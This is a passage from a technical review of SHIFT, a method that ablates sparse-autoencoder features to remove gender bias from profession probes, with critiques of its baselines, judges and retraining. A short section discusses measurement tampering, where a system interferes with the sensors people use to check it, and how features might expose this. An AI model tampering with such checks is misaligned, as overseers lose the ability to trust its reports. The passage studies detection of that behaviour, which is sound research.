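Marks and colleagues give an example of each verdict. A feature in the fourth layer's attention output is active on words about women in women's biographies and promotes "husband" and "née". They ablated it because they judged that it probably contributes to the classifier's preference for gender. They kept another feature, which is active on words such as "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), because it probably relates to profession. The promoted words can decide the verdict when the passages show no clear pattern, as with one feature on the Pythia list that promotes "himself", "beard" and "bald".

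Features on the list are easier to read than most features in the dictionary. In the rating study described earlier, the top biography features averaged 81.5 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the top features on a grammar task and 52.8 for randomly chosen ones. The raters tended to label a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", when its active tokens shared a grammatical property, such as being plural nouns. This kind of mistake could matter in the biography task, where someone who sees a feature active in several passages about hospitals might write "nursing" without noticing that the active token is "she" every time.

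### Two decisions about each feature

Reading more text can help establish what a feature represents, but whether the classifier should use that feature depends on what the classifier is for. Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on profession, so they reversed the exercise and ablated profession features to make the probes better at predicting gender. A team predicting profession would therefore keep a nursing feature that a team predicting gender would remove, even if both describe it in the same way.

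Some features would be hard to classify even with a perfect description. A feature for midwifery is evidence of a person's profession and, statistically, of their gender. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary by annotator and task. They give one verdict per feature and do not report how often two judges would agree.

An investigator also has to decide what to do with features that nobody can interpret. Marks and colleagues left the uninterpretable Gemma features in place, which lowers the risk of damaging the classifier but may leave a spurious signal in it. Removing every feature with no evident connection to the task may instead discard part of the intended signal.

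### How much the human selection adds

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features irrelevant to profession, leaving 12 for Pythia and three for Gemma. These judgments are good evidence that both probes depend heavily on gender, and the researchers made them without any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

They are weaker evidence that a person is good at choosing which features to remove. A judge who rejected every feature without reading it would agree with the human verdicts on 82% of the Pythia list and 93% of the Gemma list. Marks and colleagues do not report the obvious control, ablating the whole list, so we can't tell how much of the improvement after ablation comes from the human choices and how much from the ranking that produced the list.

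Two of their other comparisons do not fill this gap. In one, they ablated the same number of randomly selected features, which had almost no effect. Those features almost certainly came from the full dictionaries rather than from the ranked lists. Any 43 of the 46 features on the Gemma list would include at least 40 that the human rejected, and removing those would very likely have changed the probe. The comparison therefore shows only that the ranking matters.

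The other comparison is a skyline that uses the balanced set to pick the features on the list most responsible for predicting gender, 55 for Pythia and 43 for Gemma. Marks and colleagues conclude from it that the human selection was optimal or nearly so. But because both selections come from the same list, they must share at least 43 of 55 features for Pythia and 40 of 43 for Gemma, so they could hardly have differed much, regardless of the human's skill.

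Reading the list is more clearly useful before any ablation, because a reader can tell from it whether the classifier needs repair. A probe trained on balanced biographies would presumably have mostly profession features on its list, and ablating them all would damage a sound classifier. Marks similarly suggests that, when two classifiers behave identically, we should prefer the one with fewer suspicious features. A plain count is crude, since one signal can appear as several features in successive layers. Comparing the total attribution of the suspicious features within a single layer would probably be fairer.

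### Descriptions written by a language model

A person can read 67 features in an afternoon but not half a million, so researchers often have a language model write the descriptions. Peng and colleagues outline the basic method, in which the model reads texts on which the feature is highly active and others on which it is not, then describes what the first group has in common. A model then uses only that description to mark where the concept is present in new texts, and the description is scored by how well those marks agree with the feature's real activations.

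Versions of the method differ mainly in which texts they sample and what the scoring model has to predict.

- *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses the 40 most active examples, each with 32 tokens of context. The scoring model decides whether any token in a sentence activates the feature.
- *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) draws active examples only from the top tenth of observed activations and matches them with an equal number of inactive ones. It uses 50 examples to write a description and 200 others to test it.
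- *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups documents by how strongly they activate the feature and samples from every group. The scoring model predicts each document's group, and the score is the rank correlation between predicted and true groups.

The last version is the most demanding, because a description has to account for weak activations as well as strong ones. A feature may activate at full strength on "nurse" and at a tenth of that on any female name. A test that uses only the strongest examples would miss the names, which are common enough in biographies to affect the classifier.

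A short list of features is cheap to describe and score. In the study of language-specific features, doing this for 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for scoring. At that rate, the Pythia list would cost about $6, and all 524,288 features that could affect the probe would cost about $48,500.

A description can score well and still miss the distinction that matters. In a hypothetical example, a feature responds to women who work in hospitals, and a model describes it as "nurses". Of 100 texts that activate the feature, 90 mention nurses, and so do 5 of 100 texts that don't activate it. The F1 score combines the share of active texts that the description identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Here it is 0.92 out of 1. Yet the description omits gender, and a judge who trusted it would keep a partly spurious feature. The scoring texts would have to include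 several male nurses and female surgeons to expose the mistake.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the related worry that a feature may have abnormal activations that its automatic description misses. It also repeats earlier advice to treat such descriptions only as hypotheses about what a feature represents.

### Testing a description by trying to break it

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a plausible label can be badly wrong. Earlier researchers had looked for features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, and called them reasoning features. Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest such difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature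 into text that contains no reasoning.

Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, counting small effects. In the 14 combinations that Ma and colleagues report most fully, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect.

A harder test covered 248 of the features that had resisted this one. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature. It counted if the activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on real reasoning. The second was a reasoning passage paraphrased so that it would not activate the feature. It counted if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

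The test is severe, since a model allowed up to ten attempts can perhaps find an exception to almost any description. Because every feature failed, the test does not show how a good feature would score. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features. But their result undermines the inference that a feature represents reasoning because its average activation is higher on reasoning, and the attribution scores behind a SHIFT list rely on the same kind of difference between averages.

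They offer a mathematical reason to expect such failures. Suppose an activation consists of a fixed cue of strength $a$ along one direction, such as the word "wait", and a varied part of typical size $b$ spread evenly over $n$ other directions. Even with a dictionary that contains all the right directions, the L1 penalty reduces every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The cue is one large coefficient and survives. The varied part consists of many small ones, and the expected share of its squared size that survives is at most

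$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps 64% of its squared size. The varied part keeps at most 5.4% if spread over 100 directions, and less than 0.01% if spread over 400. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK dictionaries. The model is highly simplified, but it suggests that a dictionary may represent "she" much more faithfully than the many ways a biography can sound academic. If so, a list could overstate a classifier's reliance on gender relative to profession.

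The biography features hold up fairly well against this criticism because their labels are so narrow. If inserting "she" into a text activates a feature labeled "female pronouns", the label passes the test, whereas the same result would refute the label "biographies of women". *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* objects that the task is too simple to validate the method.

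For less obvious features, it helps to check whether the evidence supports a conceptual label or only a surface rule, such as an exact word or fixed phrase. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a language model to decide this from ten typical strong activations of each feature. A feature counts as conceptual only if no surface rule is enough to explain the activations and one coherent concept best explains at least six of the ten.

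### A language model as the judge

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human annotator with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, so that they could run SHIFT on many dictionaries. For each feature, the model receives the five most activating passages from a sample of 10,000 web texts and the five most promoted tokens. It summarizes the passages, then the tokens, briefly discusses its decision, and scores how closely the feature relates to each listed concept, such as "gender" or "nurse".

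| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 4 | Most passages and promoted tokens clearly relate to the concept |
| 3 | About half relate to it directly |
| 2 | Only some passages relate to it directly, and some more distantly |
| 1 | No passage relates to it directly, but single tokens relate distantly to its general domain |
| 0 | No passage relates to it even distantly |

Scoring a feature against a named concept is easier than writing a description, because the judge only has to recognize the concept. But a judge that scores features for gender can't discover a spurious signal that nobody thought to list. Karvonen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by ablating every feature that the judge rates as unrelated to the intended concept, whatever else it represents. The drawback is that this also removes unreadable features, since they prompt the judge to treat a feature with no coherent description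 as unrelated to every concept.

To check the judge, Karvonen and colleagues labeled 60 examples by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A judge who rejects everything has a kappa of zero, however often the human also rejects. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If these were yes-or-no judgments and both raters said yes half the time, the two figures would correspond to agreement on 72% and 79% of features.

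Karvonen and colleagues set their minimum at 0.4, so both figures pass, but neither is high for concepts as familiar as gender and nursing. The figures may also overstate agreement, because the team revised the prompt after studying examples on which the judge and the human disagreed, and apparently measured agreement on the same 60 examples afterwards. A newer model might do better as the judge.

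The judge typically erred by giving a score of 0 to a feature that was related to the concept. When the concept is profession, this error makes the procedure ablate a feature the classifier should keep. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count any score of 1 or more as related, which catches more of these features but also includes some that are only remotely related. Such errors matter less for comparing dictionaries, where scores with and without the judge correlate at 0.81, than for judging a particular feature correctly.

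### Whether web text supplies the missing examples

The judge interprets features using general web text, which contains the female professors and male nurses missing from the ambiguous set. In *Hard DBIC*, an online exchange about discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers, a reader suggests to Marks that the interpretation step works mostly because of those examples. If so, the biography experiment is closer to the relaxed version of the problem than to the hard one.

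Marks disagrees. He strongly expects that the features would have been about as easy to read using the ambiguous biographies alone, since a pronoun feature looks much the same in either kind of text. He sees no fundamental reason why even subtler signals would require disambiguating examples.

His answer is a prediction, and it is more convincing for some features than others. The feature that promotes "husband" and "née" is active on words about women in women's biographies. In the ambiguous set, every woman is also a nurse, so those texts could not show whether the relevant context is gender or profession. The promoted words would still point to gender, and calculating them requires only the model's weights. The prediction would be easy to test by giving one group of judges web text and another only the ambiguous biographies, then comparing their verdicts.

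The dispute matters less when an investigator can write the missing examples. Anyone can write a sentence about a female professor and check whether a feature is active on it, and Ma and colleagues' counterexamples work this way. Writing examples departs from the strict version of the problem but still requires no labeled data, though the investigator must know what a disambiguating example would look like.

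### "True" and "true according to smart humans"

Marks himself describes a case where he expects the reading step to fail completely. One classifier labels statements as true or false according to the best guess of a model that knows more than any human. Another labels them by whether smart humans would believe them. The two agree on every statement that people can reliably check, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and those are the only statements with trustworthy labels. The ranking step might well produce a feature for "true" from the first classifier and one for "true according to smart humans" from the second, and a person would then have to tell the two features apart.

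Reading the passages that activate each feature does little to help a person tell the feature for "true" from the feature for human belief, because the reader is also human. Both features are active on statements the reader believes and inactive on those the reader rejects, except where humans are wrong. In those cases, the activations of the feature for "true" don't match the reader's beliefs, so the reader will probably conclude that it is noisy. The feature for human belief looks cleaner, so an honest judge could easily reject the feature for "true" by mistake. Web text solves this problem for gender because a reader can recognize a female professor in a passage, but it doesn't help here because a reader can't recognize a false statement that every expert believes.

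The difficulty arises because researchers currently interpret features by looking at their inputs and outputs. SHIFT was supposed to avoid judging a classifier by its behavior, but it still judges each feature by the feature's behavior. Marks regards his biography experiment as some evidence against the most pessimistic conclusion, because the features there were trivial to interpret, while a gender classifier and a profession classifier were impossible to tell apart by their outputs. That advantage depends on the task breaking up into parts that are simpler than the whole, and truth may not break up that way.

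Other features might still reveal that a classifier is unsound. One commenter on Marks's proposal points out that a feature for how smart the questioner is would be a warning sign if it affected which answer the classifier gives and not just the wording. Marks sees more promise in cases of measurement tampering, where a system interferes with the sensors that people use to check its work. If a classifier is supposed to report whether a diamond is still in a vault but instead reports whether the camera shows one, its output should always depend on features about cameras, which a person can recognize without knowing where the diamond is.

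### Reading features by their role in the model

Marks's preferred remedy is to interpret a feature by its place in a circuit, the network of features that influence it and that it influences. A feature for human belief might take input from features about who is speaking or what experts think, while a feature for truth might not.

Marks and colleagues give a simpler example of what such a reading can add. When Pythia-70M continues a numbered sequence, the circuit contains two kinds of feature, although the behavior looks like a single mechanism. Some features detect that a string such as "Chapter", earlier followed by 3, has just appeared again without its number, and carry the 3 forward. Others turn a number into its successor. The links between them show how they combine to predict 4.

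The biography experiment did not use links between features. In the same paper, Marks and colleagues also computed circuits for thousands of behaviors that a clustering algorithm found in Pythia-70M, but they call evaluating those circuits an open problem. Yin and colleagues map links between features with the regression method described earlier, whose limits as causal evidence also apply here. Marks leaves open whether cataloging every circuit a feature belongs to would help anyone understand that feature.

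In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also avoid collecting activating texts, by training a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone. They object that descriptions inferred from observed behavior are superficial. They insert the direction into the model's activations and fine-tune the later layers to produce a description. The trained model can describe features it has not seen before, including features from other dictionaries. But if its training descriptions came from activating texts, it would learn to repeat the ambiguities in those descriptions, and could still describe a direction for "true" the same way as one for "widely believed".

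Circuits have a similar weakness, because a person can interpret a feature by its neighbors only after learning what the neighbors represent. For now, people also label the neighbors using the passages that activate them and the words they promote.

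## Removing the spurious features and retraining

In the last two steps of SHIFT, the investigator ablates the features that a person rejected from the list (55 for Pythia and 43 for Gemma) and can then retrain the probe on the ambiguous set. Retraining looks risky because the labels that led the original probe to use gender have not changed.

### How the edit works

Marks and colleagues set the rejected features to zero at every place where they have a dictionary. If $R$ is the set of rejected features in one dictionary, the activation at each token becomes

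$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in R} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i .$$

The later layers then run on $\mathbf{x}'$. Only three features from Gemma's list remain, but the probe can still classify biographies because every feature below the cut-off is also kept.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines ablation the same way and tests how well gradients predict its effect. Across four pairs of language model and dictionary, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. However, SHIFT ablates dozens of features together, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their individual effects.

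Marks and colleagues retrain by fitting a new probe to the ambiguous set in the same way as the original, but with activations from the edited model. The original probe serves as the control, since fitting a probe without the ablation would produce the same probe again.

### The results

All scores below are for the balanced set, where a classifier that ignores gender predicts gender with 50% accuracy. The oracle is the probe trained on the balanced set.

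| Method (%) | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
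| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Ablation alone removes most of the dependence on gender in both models. On Pythia, it also raises profession accuracy by almost 27 percentage points, and retraining then closes the gap to the oracle except in the worst group, where about three points remain. On Gemma, ablation raises profession accuracy only to 76.0%, and the probe reaches the oracle's 95.0% only after retraining.

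### Why Gemma loses accuracy before retraining

The earlier formulas for the training groups (male professors and female nurses) and the unseen groups (female professors and male nurses) show which groups lost accuracy.

| Average profession accuracy (%) | Pythia: training groups | Pythia: unseen groups | Gemma: training groups | Gemma: unseen groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 99.3 | 24.5 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
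| SHIFT | 92.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.1 | 91.1 | 97.4 | 92.6 |
| Oracle | 92.4 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 94.4 |

After ablation, Gemma's probe averages only 77.5% accuracy on the two groups it trained on. Its accuracy on its worst group is 50.0%. That group must be an unseen one, because if it were a training group, the other training group would need 105% to reach the average. The other unseen group must then score 99.0%. Since gender now has little influence, the probe most likely classifies almost everyone in one profession correctly, but only about half the people in the other.

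A misplaced threshold would produce this pattern. In an invented example, the probe classifies a person as a nurse if the score is above zero, and the average score is 4 for female nurses and −4 for male professors. Features for "she" contribute 5 to the nurses' average and nothing to the professors'. Ablating these features lowers the nurses' average to −1 and leaves the professors' at −4. The averages still differ by 3, but both are below zero, so the probe now classifies most of the nurses as professors. Adding 2.5 to the probe's constant would correct this.

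The ambiguous set is enough to make that correction, because the threshold can be set using only male professors and female nurses. An investigator would also have seen the drop in accuracy without any female professors or male nurses, since accuracy on new biographies of male professors and female nurses fell from 99.6% to about 77.5%.

Retraining changes the probe's weights as well as its threshold. Removing the gender features raises the training loss, and the probe can reduce it by giving more weight to words about hospitals and universities, which did little to lower the loss while the gender features were present.

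### When retraining would bring gender back

A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose the probe receives two numbers for each biography. The profession number averages $d_p$ for nurses and $-d_p$ for professors, and the gender number averages $d_g$ for women and $-d_g$ for men. Both have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier for the ambiguous set multiplies each number by its own strength, $d_p$ or $d_g$, and adds the results. Its accuracies are

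$$A_{\text{training}} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{d_p^2 + d_g^2}\right), \qquad A_{\text{unseen}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_p^2 - d_g^2}{\sqrt{d_p^2 + d_g^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table keeps the profession signal at 1.5 and weakens the gender signal.

| Gender signal $d_g$ | Training groups (%) | Unseen groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 99.4 | 24.2 |
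| 1.5 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| 1.0 | 96.4 | 75.6 |
| 0.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 |
| 0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

The top row is very close to the original Pythia probe (99.3% and 24.5%), and the row for 0.5 is fairly close to the retrained probe (95.1% and 91.1%). This is only an illustration, since the real activations have 512 dimensions rather than two. But the results are what we would expect if ablation had removed about three-quarters of the separation between men and women and left the profession signal mostly intact.

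In this model, retraining makes gender the dominant signal again whenever $d_g$ exceeds $d_p$, that is, whenever the edited activations still separate women from men better than they separate nurses from professors. A weaker gender signal still has some influence, because it helps predict the ambiguous labels. The influence of gender after retraining therefore depends on how thoroughly the ablation removed it. Evidence from poor dictionaries fits this account. When *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) cut Pythia's dictionaries to an eighth of their width, gender accuracy was 68.2% after ablation and 68.8% after retraining.

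Retraining can also reduce the influence of gender. On Pythia, it lowered gender accuracy from 54.0% to 52.0%. The original probe gives large weights to directions that carried a strong gender signal before the features were removed. If removal reduces that signal, $d_g$, from 2.0 to 0.5 and leaves the noise unchanged, the old weights correctly classify only 69.1% of examples in the unseen groups, compared with 89.7% for retrained weights.

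Accuracy on the ambiguous set is a poor measure of whether a retrained probe has gone back to using gender. In the model, accuracy on the training groups is highest when the gender signal is strongest, so an investigator who chose between two ablations by ambiguous-set accuracy after retraining would pick the one that removed less of the gender signal. Both retrained probes score higher than the oracle on the training groups and predict gender slightly better than chance, so they probably still use it a little.

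### Unused information may still be present

A probe that predicts gender with close to 50% accuracy makes little use of gender, but the edited activations may still contain it. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) examines this distinction in image classifiers. In Waterbirds, one of the datasets used, most land birds appear on land backgrounds and most water birds on water backgrounds. Lu and Ji applied seven methods for reducing reliance on the background, then trained new probes to predict the background within each type of bird. These probes averaged 84.6% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for probes on the untreated classifier.

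DFR, one of the seven methods, retrains only the last layer and leaves the features unchanged. It raised worst-group accuracy from 11.8% to 81.3%. Lu and Ji then tripled the component of each image's features along the estimated background direction and reapplied the same classifier. DFR's worst-group accuracy fell by 9.2 points on Waterbirds and by 24.5 points on CelebA, a dataset of faces in which hair color is correlated with gender. A network trained on balanced data from the start lost at most 3.0 points. Retraining had reduced the classifier's reliance on the spurious signal, but a stronger version of the signal could still affect it.

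Leftover information is a bigger concern for SHIFT than for DFR. DFR retrains on data with balanced groups, which penalizes use of the background. In SHIFT's retraining data, gender still predicts the label, so the new probe can use any gender information that the ablation misses. With a different learning rate or a longer training run, it could use more of this information than it did in Marks and colleagues' single pass through the data. The direct test would be to train a probe on the edited activations to tell male from female professors. This requires female professors, which the ambiguous set lacks, but no nurses.

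### Ablating to zero or to the average

Instead of setting each rejected feature to zero, Marks and colleagues could have used mean ablation, which sets it to its average activation $\mu_i$. If the dictionary is at the layer the probe reads, the two methods give scores that differ by

$$\sum_{i \in R} \mu_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i),$$

which is the same for every biography. Retraining can absorb this difference into the probe's constant, so the choice hardly matters afterwards. Without retraining, it can matter a great deal. In the invented example above, mean ablation would replace the "she" features' contribution with 2.5 for everyone, giving averages of 1.5 for nurses and −1.5 for professors. The threshold would then be in the right place. Mean ablation might therefore have prevented part of Gemma's loss, though most of Gemma's rejected features could have been in earlier layers,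 where the difference is no longer a constant.

An unusual value in an earlier layer can disrupt the computations that follow. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation of attention heads and feed-forward blocks as more aggressive than mean ablation. All these components add their outputs to the same running total, so removing even an irrelevant one can give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive. Replacing the output with its average at least preserves what the component usually adds. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that in image networks, ablation to zero did significantly less damage than ablation to the mean.

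Zero seems a more natural ablation value for a sparse feature than for an attention head, because the feature is already zero on most tokens. If a pronoun feature has an activation of 5 on one token in 50 and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.1. Mean ablation would then add a weak "she" signal to every token, which the feature might never do on its own.

Even so, setting the features to zero may not be neutral. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses "spoofing" for cases where the replacement value gives the model false information as well as removing true information. In later layers, the absence of every female feature might act as evidence that the person is male, which in this task would favor "professor". The paper's remedy is to fit the replacement value by gradient descent to minimize the model's loss. An investigator could do this on the ambiguous set without reintroducing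 gender information, since a constant carries no information about the individual biography.

### When one unit carries both signals

No replacement value helps if a feature carries both the intended signal and the spurious one. Suppose a feature responds to nursing words in women's biographies. If it is kept, gender can still influence the classifier, but removing it deletes some evidence of profession, which retraining can recover only if other features also carry it. The high accuracy after retraining suggests that the ablated features held little information about profession that other features lacked.

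This problem can be severe with single neurons. Marks and colleagues planned to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They instead used the neuron skyline, which uses the balanced set to find the neurons that contribute most to predicting gender. It then mean-ablates as many neurons as SHIFT removes features. On Pythia, gender accuracy was still 73.2%. On Gemma, it rose from 81.9% to 84.3%, and worst-group accuracy dropped to 5.6%. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender are also useful for predicting profession.

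That explanation is plausible, but ablating the same number of neurons as features may be an unfair comparison. In the grammar experiments, ablating a few features eliminated the models' performance, while the same effect took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Ablating 43 neurons may therefore have been too few. The result shows that a short list of neurons works poorly for this task, but not whether a longer list would work.

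### Random features and the feature skyline

Ablating random features changed no score by more than half a point, but many of these ablations probably had almost no effect. On average, only about 27% of the features in the 16 Pythia dictionaries that come before the probe were active even once in a test batch of 512 tokens.

A better comparison would select features by another reasonable method. Guo and colleagues did this on different tasks, in which language models complete sentences, such as one about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating features chosen by gradient-based estimates of their effect changed the output more than ablating features chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. This supports ranking features by their estimated effect, though it doesn't test whether a person can pick out the spurious ones.

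The feature skyline uses the balanced set, instead of a person's judgment, to choose which features to remove. On Gemma it outperforms the person, with 80.8% profession accuracy against 76.0% and worst-group accuracy of 56.7% against 50.0%. On Pythia the two tie on profession accuracy, but the person's choices give much better worst-group accuracy, 76.0% against 62.9%. The person can beat the skyline with less information because the skyline selects features only by their effect on gender. It may remove a feature that also helps to identify nurses, which a person who reads the feature would keep.

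The skyline's Pythia figures are inconsistent, however. With four equal groups, a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender accuracy of 54.3% mean that the two unseen groups average 84.2% and the two training groups average 92.8%. An unseen group could therefore score no lower than 68.4%, even if the other scored 100%, and a training group no lower than 85.6%. The reported worst-group accuracy is 62.9%, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong or come from a different sample. The human selection may still have been better, but the 13-point advantage is not reliable evidence of it.

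Neither skyline includes retraining, so neither shows how much of the final 93.1% and 95.0% depends on the person's choices. A retrained feature skyline would have been more informative, because retraining corrects the misplaced threshold that makes the unretrained scores hard to compare.

### Concept bottleneck probing

The strongest competing method in the results, concept bottleneck probing, uses no dictionary. It restricts the classifier to a small set of concepts that a person names in advance. Marks and colleagues adapted it from a method for medical images. For this task, they chose 20 keywords, ten related to nursing, such as "hospital", "triage" and "medication", and ten related to academia, such as "tenure", "dissertation" and "sabbatical".

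They ran each keyword through the language model and took the penultimate layer's activation at its last token. They then subtracted the average over all 20 keywords, because the vectors were otherwise too similar to one another. If $\mathbf{c}_k$ is the resulting vector for keyword $k$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ the average activation of a biography, the classifier receives only the 20 cosine similarities

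$$z_k = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{c}_k}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}_k\rVert}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 20.$$

Marks and colleagues fit a logistic regression from these numbers to the labels of the ambiguous set. The new classifier has no separate input for gender, but gender can still enter through the keywords. The vector for "nurse" may point partly in the direction of "woman", which would make a woman's biography more similar to it than a man's. This could explain the 60.1% gender accuracy on Pythia.

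On Gemma, the method reaches 90.2% accuracy for profession, 50.1% for gender and 86.7% in the worst group. It does far better than SHIFT without retraining, but SHIFT with retraining is a fairer comparison because it also fits a new classifier to the ambiguous labels. Retrained SHIFT scores 4.8 points higher on profession and 6.2 points higher in the worst group. Someone who needs a usable profession classifier might reasonably accept the lower accuracy, since writing 20 words takes a few minutes, while SHIFT requires dictionaries for the model and a person to read 46 features.

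The two methods require different knowledge from the person using them. For concept bottleneck probing, someone has to describe the intended signal in advance, which is easy for nursing but would be hard for a property such as honesty. The method works without anyone identifying the spurious signal, so a team that used it would get a classifier nearly free of gender bias without learning that the original had relied on gender. The keywords therefore can't replace the list of features for finding out what an existing classifier learned.

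### How much two professions can show

The biography results show that the procedure can work in two language models of very different sizes. Each score is a single figure with no range over repeated runs, so a difference such as 93.1% versus 93.0% is not meaningful.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the setup. Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on the same two professions with Gemma-2-2B and got 86% accuracy for profession and 64% for gender, nearly the reverse of the original probe here. With large training batches, the probe's gender accuracy stayed below 55%, while smaller batches made it learn a more even mix of the two signals. A high learning rate made both the direction and the strength of the bias less predictable. The same settings could presumably change what a probe learns during retraining, so one successful run is limited evidence that the next will avoid using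 gender.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried a second pair of professions, architects and journalists. On Pythia, ablation without retraining raised profession accuracy from 63% to 88% and lowered gender accuracy from 86% to 53%. For professors and nurses, profession accuracy rose from 72% to 91% and gender accuracy fell from 77% to 52%. The method therefore doesn't depend on something peculiar to nursing. However, these are the best results from any of the dictionaries they tried, and they selected class pairs for which the probe learned both signals reasonably well.

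Both pairs of professions have the same spurious signal, gender, which English marks with a few very common words. That makes the signal easy to find among the autoencoder's features, recognize and remove. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that deleting those words would have worked as well. Testing a second pair of professions doesn't address that objection, which would require a spurious signal that no short list of words can capture, such as a reviewer's tone or a writer's apparent expertise.

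## Checking whether the dictionary was needed

SHIFT removed nearly all of the biography probe's dependence on gender, but a much simpler edit might have done the same. In 2025, critics of the experiment reran it on Pythia-70M, first with only part of the ablation and then without any dictionary.

### Ten features that stand for words

Marks and colleagues ablated 55 features, 10 from the dictionary for the input embeddings and 45 from dictionaries for later parts of the model. The critics ablated each group separately, without retraining the probe.

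| Features ablated | Profession (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| 45 later features | 84 | 58.5 |
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |

The ten embedding features alone produce 89% of the gain in profession accuracy and 93% of the gain in the worst group. Karvonen and colleagues had already found the same pattern with their own probe, whose profession accuracy rose from 59% to 86% when they ablated only the embedding features, to 84% when they ablated only the later ones, and to 88% when they ablated both.

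This matters because an embedding doesn't depend on context. Pythia looks up a fixed vector $\mathbf{e}(t)$ for each token $t$, and the features of that vector depend only on the token, so ablating them only edits the lookup table. The word "she" gets the same new vector in every biography, whether it refers to a nurse or to one of her patients. Most of SHIFT's success before retraining could have come from editing the vectors of a few words.

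The later features alone raise profession accuracy by about 22 points, nearly as much as the 24 from the embedding features, but using both raises it by only 27. Many of the later features probably just carry forward information from the gendered words. The embedding dictionary isn't essential either, since Karvonen and colleagues' single TopK dictionary at the probe's own layer gave 90% accuracy.

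### Deleting the words

The critics then deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new probe on the ambiguous set. With layer 1 activations, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy for profession and 89.2% in the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

On layer 4, which the original probe reads, word deletion gave only 86.5% for profession, almost seven points below SHIFT. Word deletion catches up only when the probe also moves to an earlier layer, and someone with only the ambiguous set would need a reason to move it. Still, choosing another layer is far easier than training dictionaries, so a fair comparison should allow it.

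The later layer may do worse because the model has had more opportunity to infer gender from the remaining clues, such as first names. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names as well, classifiers could still predict gender on a sample balanced across 21 occupations, with 65.5% accuracy from word counts and 68.2% with a neural network. They concluded that deleting every word correlated with gender would not be feasible.

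The critics also tried a different model whose embeddings worked better for this purpose than Pythia's. A probe on the average embedding, trained on ambiguous biographies without the gendered words, reached 92.7% on the balanced set. Training on balanced data gave 89%, although both figures come from a single run. For a text of $T$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, such a probe computes

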